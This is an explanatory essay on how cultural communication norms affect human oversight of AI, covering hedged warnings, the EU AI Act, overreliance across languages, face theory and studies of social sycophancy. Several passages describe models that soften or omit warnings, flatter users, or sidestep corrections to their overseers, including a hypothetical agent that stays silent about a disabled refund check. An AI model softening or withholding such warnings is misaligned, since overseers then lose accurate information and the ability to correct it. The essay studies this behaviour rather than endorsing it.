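# Cross-cultural communication norms in human oversight of AI systems

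## Human oversight, learned communication norms and what culture can explain

Human oversight of an AI system means monitoring the system, judging its output, and being able to correct, overrule or stop it. Overseers include a radiologist who checks the findings of a scan-reading program, a supervisor who approves a software agent's actions, and an evaluator, who tests or rates a system's answers. Overseers learn much of what they know about a system through words. When the system, or a colleague lower in the reporting chain, reports a possible problem in writing, the overseer has to judge how serious it is.

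Communication norms are habits such as how bluntly to name a fault, how to contradict a boss and how to refuse without giving offence. People learn them early, mostly without noticing. The norms differ between countries, but also between professions, firms and families. A mismatch occurs when the writer and reader of a message follow different norms and the message loses its meaning or urgency as a result. With AI systems, either the writer or the reader is a model, whose way of communicating comes from training rather than upbringing.

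### What overseers do, and where they depend on language

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as one or more people deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when professional judgment, established criteria or the law call for it. It also divides this work into layers. In its hospital example, an AI tool marks suspected bleeding in head scans, and radiologists or emergency clinicians decide what to do about each patient. A senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and a clinical safety officer checks whether the tool's performance drifts. The people in the upper layers depend heavily on what those below pass on, so a mismatch between two humans can do as much damage as one between a human and the tool.

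An overseer reading a report must infer from its wording how likely a fault is, how bad it would be, and whether the writer wants anything done. Rating answers also requires interpretation, even though the result is a number or a choice between two answers. An evaluator has to decide whether a polite answer is evasive, and then what "slightly harmful" means on the form. Whoever uses the ratings must then interpret them too.

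Overseers approve an action based on a description of it, often one that the agent itself has written. *Human in the loop*, the usual phrase for such arrangements, covers roles in which people see very different parts of the system, according to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026). A user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong value in one of the commands that carry it out. Even when a system has a stop button, someone has to decide to press it, usually based on a message. Without a button, the overseer has to stop the system in words, and may write "perhaps we should hold off for now" and expect the agent to take that as an order.

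Overseers can miss a warning because they are not paying attention, rather than because they misread it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes approval fatigue, in which users who confirm one prompt after another stop paying attention to what they confirm. An overseer in that state would miss even a blunt warning. The work is a position paper that draws partly on users' accounts of their own work, so it does not establish how common the problem is. Still, any claim that culture explains missed warnings has to rule out fatigue, as well as a shortcut the paper reports among experienced developers, who treat an agent's plan as a reliable stand-in for what the agent will do.

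### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has put several of these tasks into law. Article 14 of its AI Act applies to high-risk systems, and its duties fall first on the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14*, the provider must supply the system in such a way that overseers can:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies;
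- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on a system's output;
- interpret that output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt it safely with a stop button or a similar procedure.

An extra rule for remote biometric identification requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, acts on it. There are exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

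Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's page on *Article 26*. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, call the division of responsibility between providers and deployers asymmetric. Awareness of automation bias is a modest target, because a person can know about the bias and still accept a wrong answer. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 mentions communication norms. The closest duty is correct interpretation, and the only aids Article 14 names for it are "the interpretation tools and methods available".

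As of October 2026, these duties do not yet apply. Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in the regulated products of Annex I. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that Annex III covers areas such as recruitment, creditworthiness, education, biometrics and law enforcement, while Annex I covers products such as medical devices and lifts. It attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow work on national authorities. An agent that tests an online shop's payments software would not obviously fall under either annex, so Article 14 is probably not a legal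 duty for its supervisors, though it is a useful description of good oversight.

### The refund module

Suppose such an agent has spent the night checking an update to the shop's payments software. Two supervisors read its morning report, which contains the sentence "It might be worth looking at the refund module again before release."

The first has always worked with people who say "this is broken" when something is broken, so she reads "might be worth" as an optional suggestion. As she understands it, the agent ran its checks, reported no error, and added an idea for anyone who has time. She makes a note for next week and releases the update at nine.

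The second overseer learned the job in an office where nobody told a manager outright that a release was unsafe. A junior who had found a serious fault would mention the module, suggest another look, and leave the manager to draw the conclusion. The overseer notices that the agent singled out one module and wrote "before release". He stops the release and asks for the logs.

Both readings fit the words. "Might" can be a hedge, which marks the speaker's uncertainty, or a softener, which spares the listener's feelings or standing, and the two look the same in writing. "Before release" sets a deadline without giving an instruction. The message also leaves out what the agent found, which could be a clumsy variable name or a bug that sends refunds twice when a connection drops.

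The decision depends on that gap. Suppose a day's delay costs the shop €2,000, a faulty refund module would cost €100,000, and a second look would find any serious fault. Delay then saves money on average if the probability of a serious fault is above 2 per cent. The agent gave no figure, and the first supervisor took its sentence to mean that the probability was below 2 per cent, while the second took it to mean that the probability was above.

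The second supervisor's inference works for a colleague who softens a warning because bluntness would damage somebody's standing, and who would not have mentioned a trivial problem at all. A model, however, may attach "it might be worth" to both serious and trivial findings because its training rewarded the phrase. The wording then doesn't indicate severity. The second supervisor's mistake would do less harm than the first's, but after ten false alarms he will probably read the phrase as the first supervisor does.

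Developers shape a model's manner of speaking mainly through preference training and written guidelines. In preference training, evaluators compare two or more answers to the same request, and their choices are recorded as preference data. Developers usually use these data to fit a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score *r* such that the probability of choosing answer A over answer B rises with the difference *r*(A) − *r*(B). They then adjust the first model until its answers score higher. Because a single score combines content and tone, if evaluators favour gentle wording, the model can learn to soften warnings as well. The choice of evaluators also matters. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) notes that most datasets of human feedback for safety and alignment draw on a geographically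 narrow pool. Developers also write guidelines and train models to follow them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes adjustable defaults on directness, warmth and the avoidance of sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy. It acknowledges that OpenAI's production models do not yet fully match the Model Spec. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which the company says directly shapes the behaviour of its Claude models, rejects help of a "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt" kind. Directness and warmth can conflict when a model has to tell someone that their release is unsafe, and its training then determines the wording.

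### Measures of culture

Researchers use several measures to describe norms like those of the two supervisors. These measures do not all capture the same thing, and none was originally developed to study how people interpret machines.

The oldest comes from the anthropologist Edward T. Hall, who distinguished high-context from low-context communication in *Beyond Culture* (1976). Words carry most of the meaning in low-context communication, while much of the meaning in high-context communication comes from what speaker and listener already share, including their relationship and the occasion. Rose (2025), in *Differences in Language*, gives the textbook case of a Boston negotiator who flies home from Tokyo believing he has a deal, because he took a "maybe" for a yes with details to follow when it meant no. The second supervisor reads the refund sentence in the high-context way. Hall worked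 from observation and published no questionnaire or country scores, so any number for a country's "context" comes from someone else.

In *Culture's Consequences* (1980), the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede used surveys of IBM employees in dozens of countries to score countries on four dimensions. Power distance is how far members of a group accept unequal power as normal. Individualism, as opposed to collectivism, concerns whether people look after themselves or belong to groups that look after them. Uncertainty avoidance is how threatened people feel by ambiguous situations. Masculinity, as opposed to femininity, is Hofstede's term for preferring achievement over care and modesty. He later added long-term orientation and indulgence. Power distance is most clearly relevant to oversight, because it concerns what happens when a junior thinks a senior is wrong.

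No dimension on that list measures directness. Rose uses uncertainty avoidance as a proxy, associating high scores with direct speech. But Hofstede's tables put Japan near the top of that dimension, and the misunderstood "maybe" in Rose's example comes from a Japanese negotiator. A study that uses a Hofstede score as a proxy for directness needs separate evidence that the two are correlated.

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel based their map of cultural values on the World Values Survey, which interviews the general public in repeated waves. The map has two axes. One runs from traditional values (religion, family ties, respect for authority) to secular ones. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values such as tolerance and participation. Saakyan and colleagues report that the two axes account for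 over 70 per cent of the variance between countries in the survey's answers. Researchers group the countries on the map into cultural zones that need not be geographical. Guatemala and the Philippines, for example, both belong to "Latin America". The map describes what people value, so any claim about how they phrase a warning needs a separate argument.

Michele Gelfand and colleagues, who compared 33 nations in *Differences Between Tight and Loose Cultures* (2011), defined cultural tightness by the strength of a society's norms and how little deviation people tolerate. Tightness doesn't depend on what the norms are, so a tight workplace could enforce bluntness as firmly as another enforces tact.

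Angela Leung and Dov Cohen, in *Within- and Between-Culture Variation* (2011), sorted cultures by where a person's worth comes from. In a dignity culture, people are born with worth that others cannot take away. In a face culture, worth depends on how others regard a person within a settled hierarchy, so people avoid claiming more standing than others grant them or damaging anyone else's. In an honour culture, people must claim and defend their worth, because an unanswered insult diminishes it. These differences matter most for oversight when one party has to correct the other in front of colleagues.

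### From a country's score to a person

Hofstede's scores are the most widely used of these measures and have drawn heavy criticism. In *Hofstede's Model of National Cultural Differences and Their Consequences* (2002), Brendan McSweeney objected that employees of a single company cannot represent a nation, that some national samples were tiny (one round in Pakistan covered 37 people), and that Hofstede assumed the uniform national culture he claimed to find. Hofstede replied that using a single employer was a strength, because when people do similar jobs for the same firm, nationality is the main thing left to explain their differences.

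That reply works only if IBM's staff differed from their compatriots by about the same amount in every country. An IBM salesman around 1970 was perhaps an ordinary middle-class employee in Sweden but a member of a small elite in Pakistan. If so, the comparison between the two countries is off by an unknown amount. Hofstede's data are also old. Saakyan and colleagues chose the World Values Survey instead partly because nobody has updated his data with comparable cross-national waves.

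Even a perfect country average would not describe an individual. Assuming that it does is called the ecological fallacy, and W. S. Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950) is the classic demonstration. In the 1930 US census, states with a larger share of foreign-born residents had less illiteracy, even though foreign-born people were more often illiterate than native-born people, because immigrants had settled in states where native-born literacy was high. A correlation between group averages can therefore be the opposite of the correlation between individuals.

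Even where the direction holds, predictions about individuals remain poor. If two countries average 40 and 60 on a scale of acceptance of authority, and scores within each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25, a random person from the lower-scoring country will score higher than a random person from the other about 29 per cent of the time. The figure of 70 per cent for the Inglehart-Welzel axes covers only differences between countries, not differences between people in the same country. Saakyan and colleagues find that cultural zone helps to predict safety ratings, but adding it reduced the unexplained variance between raters by only about 5 per cent on average. Leung and Cohen include individual variation in their theory, in which some members of every culture reject its prevailing logic and behave differently from those who endorse it.

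Researchers often know only a person's language or nationality, and neither is the same as culture. Spanish speakers in Madrid and Lima may have quite different ideas about contradicting a manager, and Swiss citizens share a nationality but have four national languages. An experimenter who asks a model the same question in English and then in Japanese has changed only the language of the question, not the person who will read the answer.

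Safety datasets have the same weakness. None of the eight that Saakyan and colleagues analysed records which culture the raters identify with, so the researchers had to infer it from geography. They preferred country of birth or of longest residence to current residence, since a recent immigrant may not have adopted local norms. They also preferred country of birth to nationality, because a rater with two nationalities may report whichever earns more on a crowd-work platform. These choices are sensible, but they would not tell the two supervisors apart if both were born in the same town, because the difference between them came from the offices where each learned the job.

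## Indirect warnings and how overseers read them

The two supervisors disagreed about a sentence that never states that anything is wrong, doesn't specify what to check, and contains the word "might". A warning can have any one of these features without the others, and each causes different problems for an overseer.

### Indirectness, vagueness, hedges and softeners

An indirect message leaves the listener to infer something the speaker hasn't stated. It can still be precise. "The refund test failed in 14 of 200 runs, and the release is at nine" gives exact figures and expresses no doubt, but the overseer has to infer that the release should wait. A direct message can also be vague. "The refund module has serious faults, so stop the release soon" is an explicit request, although "serious" and "soon" have no clear limits. An overseer can usually clear up vagueness by asking for details. Indirectness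 is harder to deal with, because an overseer who misses the implied request has no reason to ask.

*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on how language models express doubt, lists several kinds of hedge: verbs such as "think" and "believe", modal verbs such as "might", and adverbs such as "probably". Softeners spare feelings without expressing doubt. Some, such as "unfortunately", are easy to tell from hedges, but others use the same words. For example, people often correct an error by saying "you may have skipped a test". If the speaker has read only half the log, "may" is a hedge, and the sentence directly states an uncertain belief. But if they know from the full log that the test never ran, "may" is a softener, and the sentence is indirect.

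AI research often doesn't distinguish hedges that express doubt from hedges that express tact. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), which tests how models communicate risk, describes hedging language as words that "soften a statement", such as "somewhat" and "possibly". A count of hedges based on that description would include both kinds without separating them.

### Doubt or tact

Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006), in *Tactful or Doubtful?*, showed that people read the same word sometimes as doubt and sometimes as tact. They asked 810 adults in France to imagine a family doctor telling them that they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon, and then to imagine the same warning about deafness. Half the time, deafness came first. About 4 per cent of the French population developed each condition in 2000, so frequency gave no reason to read the two warnings differently. Participants rated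 how well each probability from 10 to 100 per cent matched what the doctor thought. They then chose whether he had said "possibly" because he was unsure or to break the news tactfully.

| | Insomnia | Deafness |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who read "possibly" as tact | 17.4% | 60% |
| Best-matching probability, if read as doubt | 57% | 55% |
| Best-matching probability, if read as tact | 71% | 74% |
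| Best-matching probability, all participants | 59% | 67% |

Severity mainly changed which reading people chose. Once they had chosen, their estimates for the two conditions were close. The 295 participants who heard doubt in both sentences gave average estimates of 57 per cent for insomnia and 56 per cent for deafness.

The experiment did not control which reading people adopted, though, and they reported it after giving their probabilities. Someone frightened of deafness may have given a high figure and then explained it by saying the doctor was being tactful. *Communicating Likelihood and Managing Face* (2005), an earlier experiment by the same researchers, partly addresses this problem because it varied the content of the sentence. "Possibly" and "probably" conveyed higher probabilities in criticisms and impositions than in statements that threatened nobody's standing.

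Readers are right to adjust for tact only if writers really do understate bad news. Sirota and Juanchich (2015), in *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory*, gave 132 American online workers two 50 per cent risks to pass on to a friend: that his newly bought used car would break down, and that his shares would lose value. For each risk, the participants chose one of seven phrases, from "a very small probability" to "quite probable", and gave their reason. In about 42 per cent of cases the reason was tact or caution about being wrong. In the car scenario, 51 per cent of the tactful speakers and 42 per cent of the cautious ones chose a phrase for a risk below 50 per cent, compared with 14 per cent of those who only wanted to inform. Another 42 per cent of the cautious speakers overstated the risk, presumably because they feared blame for missing a fault more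 than for raising a false alarm. A speaker may therefore say "might" for at least three reasons: to inform, to protect the listener's standing, or to protect their own.

Choosing from a list of probability phrases may push people towards hedges they would not have written themselves. Clelland and Haigh (2023), in *Politeness and the communication of uncertainty when breaking bad news*, therefore had participants play a medical specialist and write a letter in their own words, either to a patient or to the patient's family doctor. The letters to patients were longer and contained more expressions such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", but no more words such as "possibly" or "maybe". When a second group rated the letters, the tactful wording did not change the meaning they perceived. So people may use hedges to soften bad news less often in free writing than the multiple-choice experiments suggest.

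Clelland and Haigh also describe a 2016 experiment by Holtgraves and Perdew, in which people gave the opinion that a student was failing because he drank too much. Those who addressed the student rarely used uncertainty words, but they were more indirect than those who addressed a third party. Other participants took the more indirect messages to express a lower probability. In the deafness result, by contrast, people who heard tact gave a higher probability. Plausibly, readers adjust upwards only when they notice the tact. If they don't notice it, they will take a warning less seriously in the cases where its writer had the most reason to soften it.

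### Reading a hedge with Bayes' rule

How seriously an overseer should take a hedge depends on how often the speaker hedges when there is a problem, and how often when there is none. Bayes' rule combines these two rates with the frequency of problems:

*P*(problem | hedge) = *P*(hedge | problem) × *P*(problem) / *P*(hedge)

Here *P*(hedge) is the share of all the speaker's reports that contain a hedge. Suppose that 10 per cent of reports concern a real problem. Speaker A hedges in 60 per cent of the problem cases and 10 per cent of the others. Speaker B, who comes from an office where everyone writes "might" and "perhaps", hedges in 90 per cent of the problem cases and 60 per cent of the others. Out of 100 reports from each:

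| | Speaker A | Speaker B |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged reports with a problem | 6 | 9 |
| Hedged reports without a problem | 9 | 54 |
| Chance of a problem after a hedge | 6/15 = 40% | 9/63 ≈ 14% |
| Chance of a problem with no hedge | 4/85 ≈ 4.7% | 1/37 ≈ 2.7% |

A reader used to B will take a hedge from A to mean a 14 per cent risk when the risk is 40 per cent. The same reader will also think A's unhedged reports are safer than they are, because B almost never reports a problem without hedging. A reader used to A will treat B's routine "perhaps" as a serious warning.

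The misreading matters only if it changes what the reader does. If a check costs €2,000 and a missed problem costs €10,000, checking is worthwhile when the chance of a problem is above 20 per cent. The reader used to B then skips the check after A's hedge, which saves €2,000 but loses €4,000 on average. In the refund example, where a fault would cost €100,000, checking is worthwhile above 2 per cent. If one report in ten concerned such a fault, even an unhedged report from either speaker would justify a check. An overseer in that position can check everything and ignore the wording, if there is time.

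How much a reader can learn from a hedge depends on the ratio of the two hedging rates, which is 6 for A and 1.5 for B. At a ratio of 1, the speaker hedges as often when nothing is wrong as when something is, so the reader's estimate should stay at 10 per cent. Some language models may come close to a ratio of 1. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier research in which hedging made users warier of correct and incorrect answers alike, so they accepted fewer of a model's answers but their decisions were no more accurate.

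People seem to take an event's frequency into account without being asked to. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* cites experiments in which participants read the same phrase as a higher probability for common events than for rare ones. Models that read reports may overdo this. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites earlier work showing that models assign a higher number to a probability phrase when they already hold the accompanying statement to be true, and that the effect is much larger than in humans. A model that screens reports for a human overseer could therefore play down a warning just because it contradicts what the model learned in training.

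### "Likely" in Britain and China

Translation changes these readings further. In *Lost in translation?*, Harris, Corner and colleagues (2013) studied probability phrases used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The IPCC gives each phrase a numerical range. The researchers asked 110 psychology students in London and 84 in Shandong what probability each phrase implied, then repeated the study with 80 people in London's Hyde Park and 105 in a park in the Chinese city of Jinan. The Chinese participants read the phrases in Chinese, and their median answers for the high-probability phrases were far below what the IPCC intended.

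| Phrase | IPCC range | Chinese students | People in the Jinan park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | above 99% | 86.5% | 80% |
| Very likely | above 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Likely | above 66% | 50% | 50% |

The British students' answers also missed the official ranges, but generally by less. The Chinese students disagreed more among themselves. The middle half of their answers spanned 26 percentage points on average, compared with 13 for the British students.

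Translation may account for some of this, so it can't all be attributed to a Chinese way of thinking about risk. The IPCC translated "likely" as *kěnéng*, a word that Chinese speakers in an earlier study used for anything from 20 to 95 per cent. Its Chinese version of "unlikely" meant "impossible", and 51 per cent of the Chinese students gave it a probability of zero. Harris and colleagues corrected that error before comparing the countries, but acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of culture and translation in the remaining differences.

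Developers who want a model's words to match its confidence need a table that gives a probability for each hedge. The one in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), averaged from several studies of human readers, puts "very likely" at 85 per cent and "possibly" at 38 per cent. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses averages from a similar collection to choose the hedge for each level of confidence. Such a table helps only readers whose interpretations are close to the average. The median reader in Jinan, for example, would take the Chinese for "very likely" to mean 70 per cent.

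### Overreliance in five languages

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, measured both what models write and what readers do with it. They gave 7,494 multiple-choice exam questions, in parallel English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin versions, to three models released in 2024: OpenAI's GPT-4o and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. Each prompt contained ten worked examples, half expressing certainty and half uncertainty, to get the model to add a similar phrase, called an epistemic marker, to its answer. They asked each question with three different sets of examples, which gave 22,482 responses per language for each model.

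Three annotators per language then rated GPT-4o's markers as weak, moderate or strong, and classifiers trained on their ratings labelled the Llama responses. Equivalent phrases sometimes fell into different categories in different languages. "It is likely" counted as moderate in English, but its German equivalent counted as weak. "I think" counted as moderate in French and German but weak in Japanese.

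For the second half of the study, the researchers recruited 45 participants for each of French, German and Japanese, all bilingual in that language and English. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. Below each question, they saw only the beginning of an AI response, such as "It is most likely", without the answer. They then chose whether to use the AI's response or look the answer up later. Having the same people do the task in both languages helps separate the effect of the message's language from differences between participants.

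The researchers multiplied two of their results to get what they call overreliance risk. One is the share of strongly worded answers that were wrong. The other is how often participants relied on strong wording. The figures for GPT-4o are:

| | English | French | German | Japanese | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak markers, share of marked answers | 4% | 9% | – | 59% | – |
| Strong markers, share of marked answers | 42% | – | 53% | – | 80% |
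| Strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11.26% | 15.97% | 15.42% | 14.85% | 18% |
| Reliance on strong markers | 66.34% | 54.54% | 61.90% | 78.91% | not tested |
| Overreliance risk | 7.47% | 8.71% | 9.55% | 11.72% | not tested |

A dash marks a share that the paper shows only in a chart. The researchers left Mandarin out of the reliance study because the models produced hardly any weak markers in that language.

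GPT-4o's wording broadly followed the patterns linguists have documented in human speakers, who hedge a lot in Japanese and use more strong markers in German and Mandarin. Although the Japanese responses hedged often, participants relied on them more than on English ones, whether the marker was weak, moderate or strong. In German they relied on strong markers somewhat less than in English, and in French they treated markers much as they did in English.

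Rathi and colleagues describe the Japanese readers as discounting expressions of uncertainty, which may not be a mistake. In a language where "I think" accompanies most statements, the phrase resembles one of Speaker B's hedges, and a sensible reader gives it little weight. Whether it deserves any weight depends on the model. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it used strong markers, but each Llama model's accuracy was about the same whatever marker it used, so a Llama hedge carried almost no information in any of the five languages.

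### What the risk measure leaves out

Both the readers and the model contribute to the gap between 7.47 and 11.72 per cent. Reliance on strong markers was 1.19 times as high in Japanese as in English, and answers with those markers were wrong 1.32 times as often. More than half of the gap is therefore due to GPT-4o making more confidently worded mistakes in Japanese, so Japanese readers would be worse off even if they treated strong wording exactly as English readers do.

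The measure also covers only strongly worded answers and does not account for how common they are. In English, 42 per cent of GPT-4o's marked answers were strongly worded, so about 3.1 per cent of all marked answers (0.42 × 7.47) would be strongly worded, wrong and relied upon. In Japanese, 59 per cent of the markers were weak, so at most 41 per cent were strong and the corresponding figure is at most 4.8 per cent. It would be lower than the English figure if strong markers made up less than about 27 per cent of the Japanese total. The researchers conclude that greater reliance in Japanese cancels out the protection of more frequent hedges, but a measure that excludes hedged answers cannot establish this. That would require adding up reliance and errors across weak, moderate and strong answers.

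The measure also excludes answers without any marker. Even with ten examples to follow, GPT-4o produced a marker for only 29 per cent of the English prompts, compared with 77 per cent of the Japanese ones, and the researchers dropped the rest. Models seldom add markers unless a prompt asks for them, and people rely on plain answers even more than on strongly worded ones. Much of the risk in everyday use may therefore come from answers that the measure excludes.

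Finally, the two numbers in the product come from different tasks. The error rates come from exam questions in many subjects, and the reliance rates come from geography questions that the researchers chose to be too hard for participants to answer from their own knowledge. The product is a true probability only if people would rely on strong wording equally often in both tasks, and just as often when the answer is wrong as when it is right. Participants never saw a wrong answer, so they could not have spotted one, whereas a radiologist or a payments supervisor often can. The figure of 11.72 per cent is therefore more useful for comparing languages than for estimating how often an overseer would accept an error.

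### Evidence from newer models

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the study on current models, and the closest recent work covers only parts of it. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested Qwen3-4B on short stories that either settled a question or left it open. The model responded appropriately more than 90 per cent of the time in both Chinese and Italian when the story settled the question, but only 44 per cent of the time in Chinese and 64 per cent in Italian when the story left it open, because it too often sounded certain. The experiment had no human readers, and results from such a small model are weak evidence about the largest ones.

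*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, 2026) asked 15 frontier models to state their confidence on 200 multiple-choice questions and graded them with the Brier score. For a single yes-or-no outcome, this is the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best score, 0.103, but the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models did worse than a baseline of calibrated random guessing. Better models will therefore not necessarily express doubt more reliably. The benchmark compares types of question, not languages, and measures confidence stated as numbers, so it cannot show whether the Japanese pattern persists in larger models.

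*Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) reviews earlier research that found models' confidence less well calibrated outside English, especially in languages that have little training data or differ greatly from English. Poorly calibrated models can also be underconfident. In *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment* (2026), models that judged how difficult texts were gave an average confidence of 0.81 for English texts and 0.77 for texts in other languages, and may have been underconfident about the latter. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) measured features such as tentativeness in models' answers to 600 questions about personal relationships in 12 languages, and found that the effect of prompting in another language varied substantially between models. An overseer who has learned how much doubt one model's "might" conveys in Japanese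 would therefore have to learn this again for a different model.

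## Face: how models correct the people who oversee them

So far the agent's warning has been about a piece of software. Suppose the logs now show that the supervisor caused the refund fault the evening before, when she told the agent to switch off a check that stops the shop from paying the same refund twice. The agent then has to correct her in the morning report. People find such messages hard to write, and this is usually explained using the concept of face.

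### The weight of a correction

In *On Face-Work* (1955), the sociologist Erving Goffman defined face as "the positive social value a person effectively claims for himself" in an encounter. Other people can support or damage that claim, and most try to protect each other's face as well as their own, for instance by overlooking a slip. A person supervising an AI model claims to give sound instructions. As Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) note in *Social Sycophancy*, pointing out an error in someone's explanation threatens their face as a reliable source of information. Everyone has face in Goffman's sense, including members of what Leung and Cohen call dignity cultures.

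Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson built a general theory of politeness on this idea in *Politeness* (1987), using examples mainly from English, Tamil and Tzeltal, a Mayan language. They divided face into positive face, the wish for approval, and negative face, the wish to act without interference. A face-threatening act goes against one or both. Criticism threatens positive face and a request threatens negative face, so the agent's report threatens both if it also asks the supervisor to switch the check back on before nine.

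Brown and Levinson calculated the weight of a face-threatening act as a sum:

*W* = *D* + *P* + *R*

*D* is the social distance between speaker and hearer, *P* is the hearer's power over the speaker, and *R* is how serious an imposition the act is in the culture concerned. Each is scored on a short scale, say from 1 to 5. The supervisor and the agent exchange messages every day (*D* = 2), she can stop or replace it (*P* = 5), and the report attributes an expensive fault to her (*R* = 4), so the weight is 2 + 5 + 4 = 11. If a junior colleague with no power over the agent had given the instruction, *P* would be 1 and the weight 7. The units are arbitrary and adding the three values is an assumption, so the result can at best rank situations.

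The heavier the act, the further down this list Brown and Levinson expect a speaker to go:

| Strategy | What the agent might write |
|---|---|
| Say it outright | "Switching off the duplicate check, as you instructed, caused the refund fault." |
| Add approval | "Your changes made the run much faster, but switching off the duplicate check caused the refund fault." |
| Add deference | "I'm sorry to raise this, but switching off the duplicate check may have caused the refund fault." |
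| Hint | "The refund fault first appeared in the run without the duplicate check." |
| Leave out the criticism | "The refund module has a fault." |

*P* is high when the reader can stop or overrule the writer, so in oversight the vaguest corrections would go to the person who most needs a clear one. A model has no career to protect, so if its corrections become softer as the reader's rank rises, the likely cause is the human writing and ratings it learned from.

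### Objections from Japanese and Chinese

Brown and Levinson accepted that *D*, *P* and *R* take different values in different cultures, but held that people everywhere have both wants. Yoshiko Matsumoto, in *Reexamination of the Universality of Face* (1988), objected that negative face presupposes an individual guarding a private territory, whereas Japanese speakers attend mainly to their position in relation to others. One of her examples is *dōzo yoroshiku onegaishimasu*, which people say when they meet to ask, literally, that the other person treat them well. This is an imposition in Brown and Levinson's terms, but it is courteous in Japan because the speaker acknowledges depending on the hearer.

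Sachiko Ide wrote in *Formal Forms and Discernment* (1989) that Japanese speakers have to choose verb forms that suit the relationship, even in a sentence that threatens nobody's face. She called this discernment and argued that it, rather than strategy, accounts for much of Japanese politeness. Yueguo Gu argued in *Politeness Phenomena in Modern Chinese* (1990) that Chinese speakers don't normally treat an invitation as a threat to the guest's freedom, so a host who insists after a refusal is being polite. Gu also regarded politeness as a norm that society enforces, not only a way for individuals to get what they want.

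These objections mostly weaken the idea of negative face. None of the three denied that people can lose standing when someone points out their mistake, or that rank affects how others do it. Matsumoto and Ide, if anything, gave rank a larger role. So the prediction about the agent's report still holds, at least roughly. But a respectful verb form in a Japanese report isn't evidence that the writer is softening bad news, since the grammar requires the writer to choose some form anyway. And where clear advice doesn't threaten anyone's face, a vague answer deprives the overseer of information without protecting their face.

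### Social sycophancy

Most tests of sycophancy check whether a model gives up a correct answer when a user states a false belief. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, widened the idea to cover personal advice, where there is often no correct answer to compare with. They define social sycophancy as excessive preservation of the user's face, and measure four forms of it:

- validation, which reassures users about their feelings or views;
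- indirectness, which replaces clear guidance with vague suggestions;
- framing, which accepts a doubtful assumption in the question;
- moral sycophancy, which sides with whichever party to a conflict is asking.

If the supervisor asked how to make the refund module even faster, and the agent answered without mentioning the missing check, that would be framing sycophancy.

The researchers tested 11 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, on 3,027 requests for advice that people had already answered. GPT-4o judged whether each answer showed a given form of sycophancy, and it agreed with the majority of three expert annotators at least 83 per cent of the time. A model's score is the share of its answers that show the behaviour minus the share of human answers that do.

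| | Models | People | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 72% | 22% | 50 points |
| Indirectness | 84% | 21% | 63 points |
| Framing | 88% | 60% | 28 points |

The gap was about as large, averaging 46 points, for 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had decided that the writers of these posts had behaved badly. Gemini 1.5 Flash was the exception, validating these writers about as often as people did and accepting their framing less often. Model size made no consistent difference within the Llama and Mistral families.

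Preference data may be part of the cause. In three sets of advice data, 38 per cent of the preferred answers contained validation, compared with 33 per cent of the rejected ones, and the figures for indirectness were 58 and 54 per cent. The differences are small and don't show that training on the data produced the behaviour, but they are in the direction we would expect if it did. The user's wording also matters. Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, gave nine models ELEPHANT's situations in eight versions and found that asking for reassurance or expressing distress often made the models more affirming. An overseer who writes "I hope my change was all right" may get a gentler correction than one who writes "check my change".

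### Can "excessive" have one threshold?

ELEPHANT's score treats the average human answer as the right amount of face preservation. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit judgments reflect Western, and especially American, norms. In a society where advisers validated people 70 per cent of the time, the same models would exceed the norm by 2 percentage points instead of 50. For a dataset with no human answers, the researchers used a baseline of 50 per cent, also reported results for a baseline of zero, and let readers choose between them.

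All the prompts were in English. In a small test, the researchers added a sentence saying that the user came from the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany or China. The scores stayed similar, so the models hardly adapted to a stated nationality. Whether they should adapt remains an open question.

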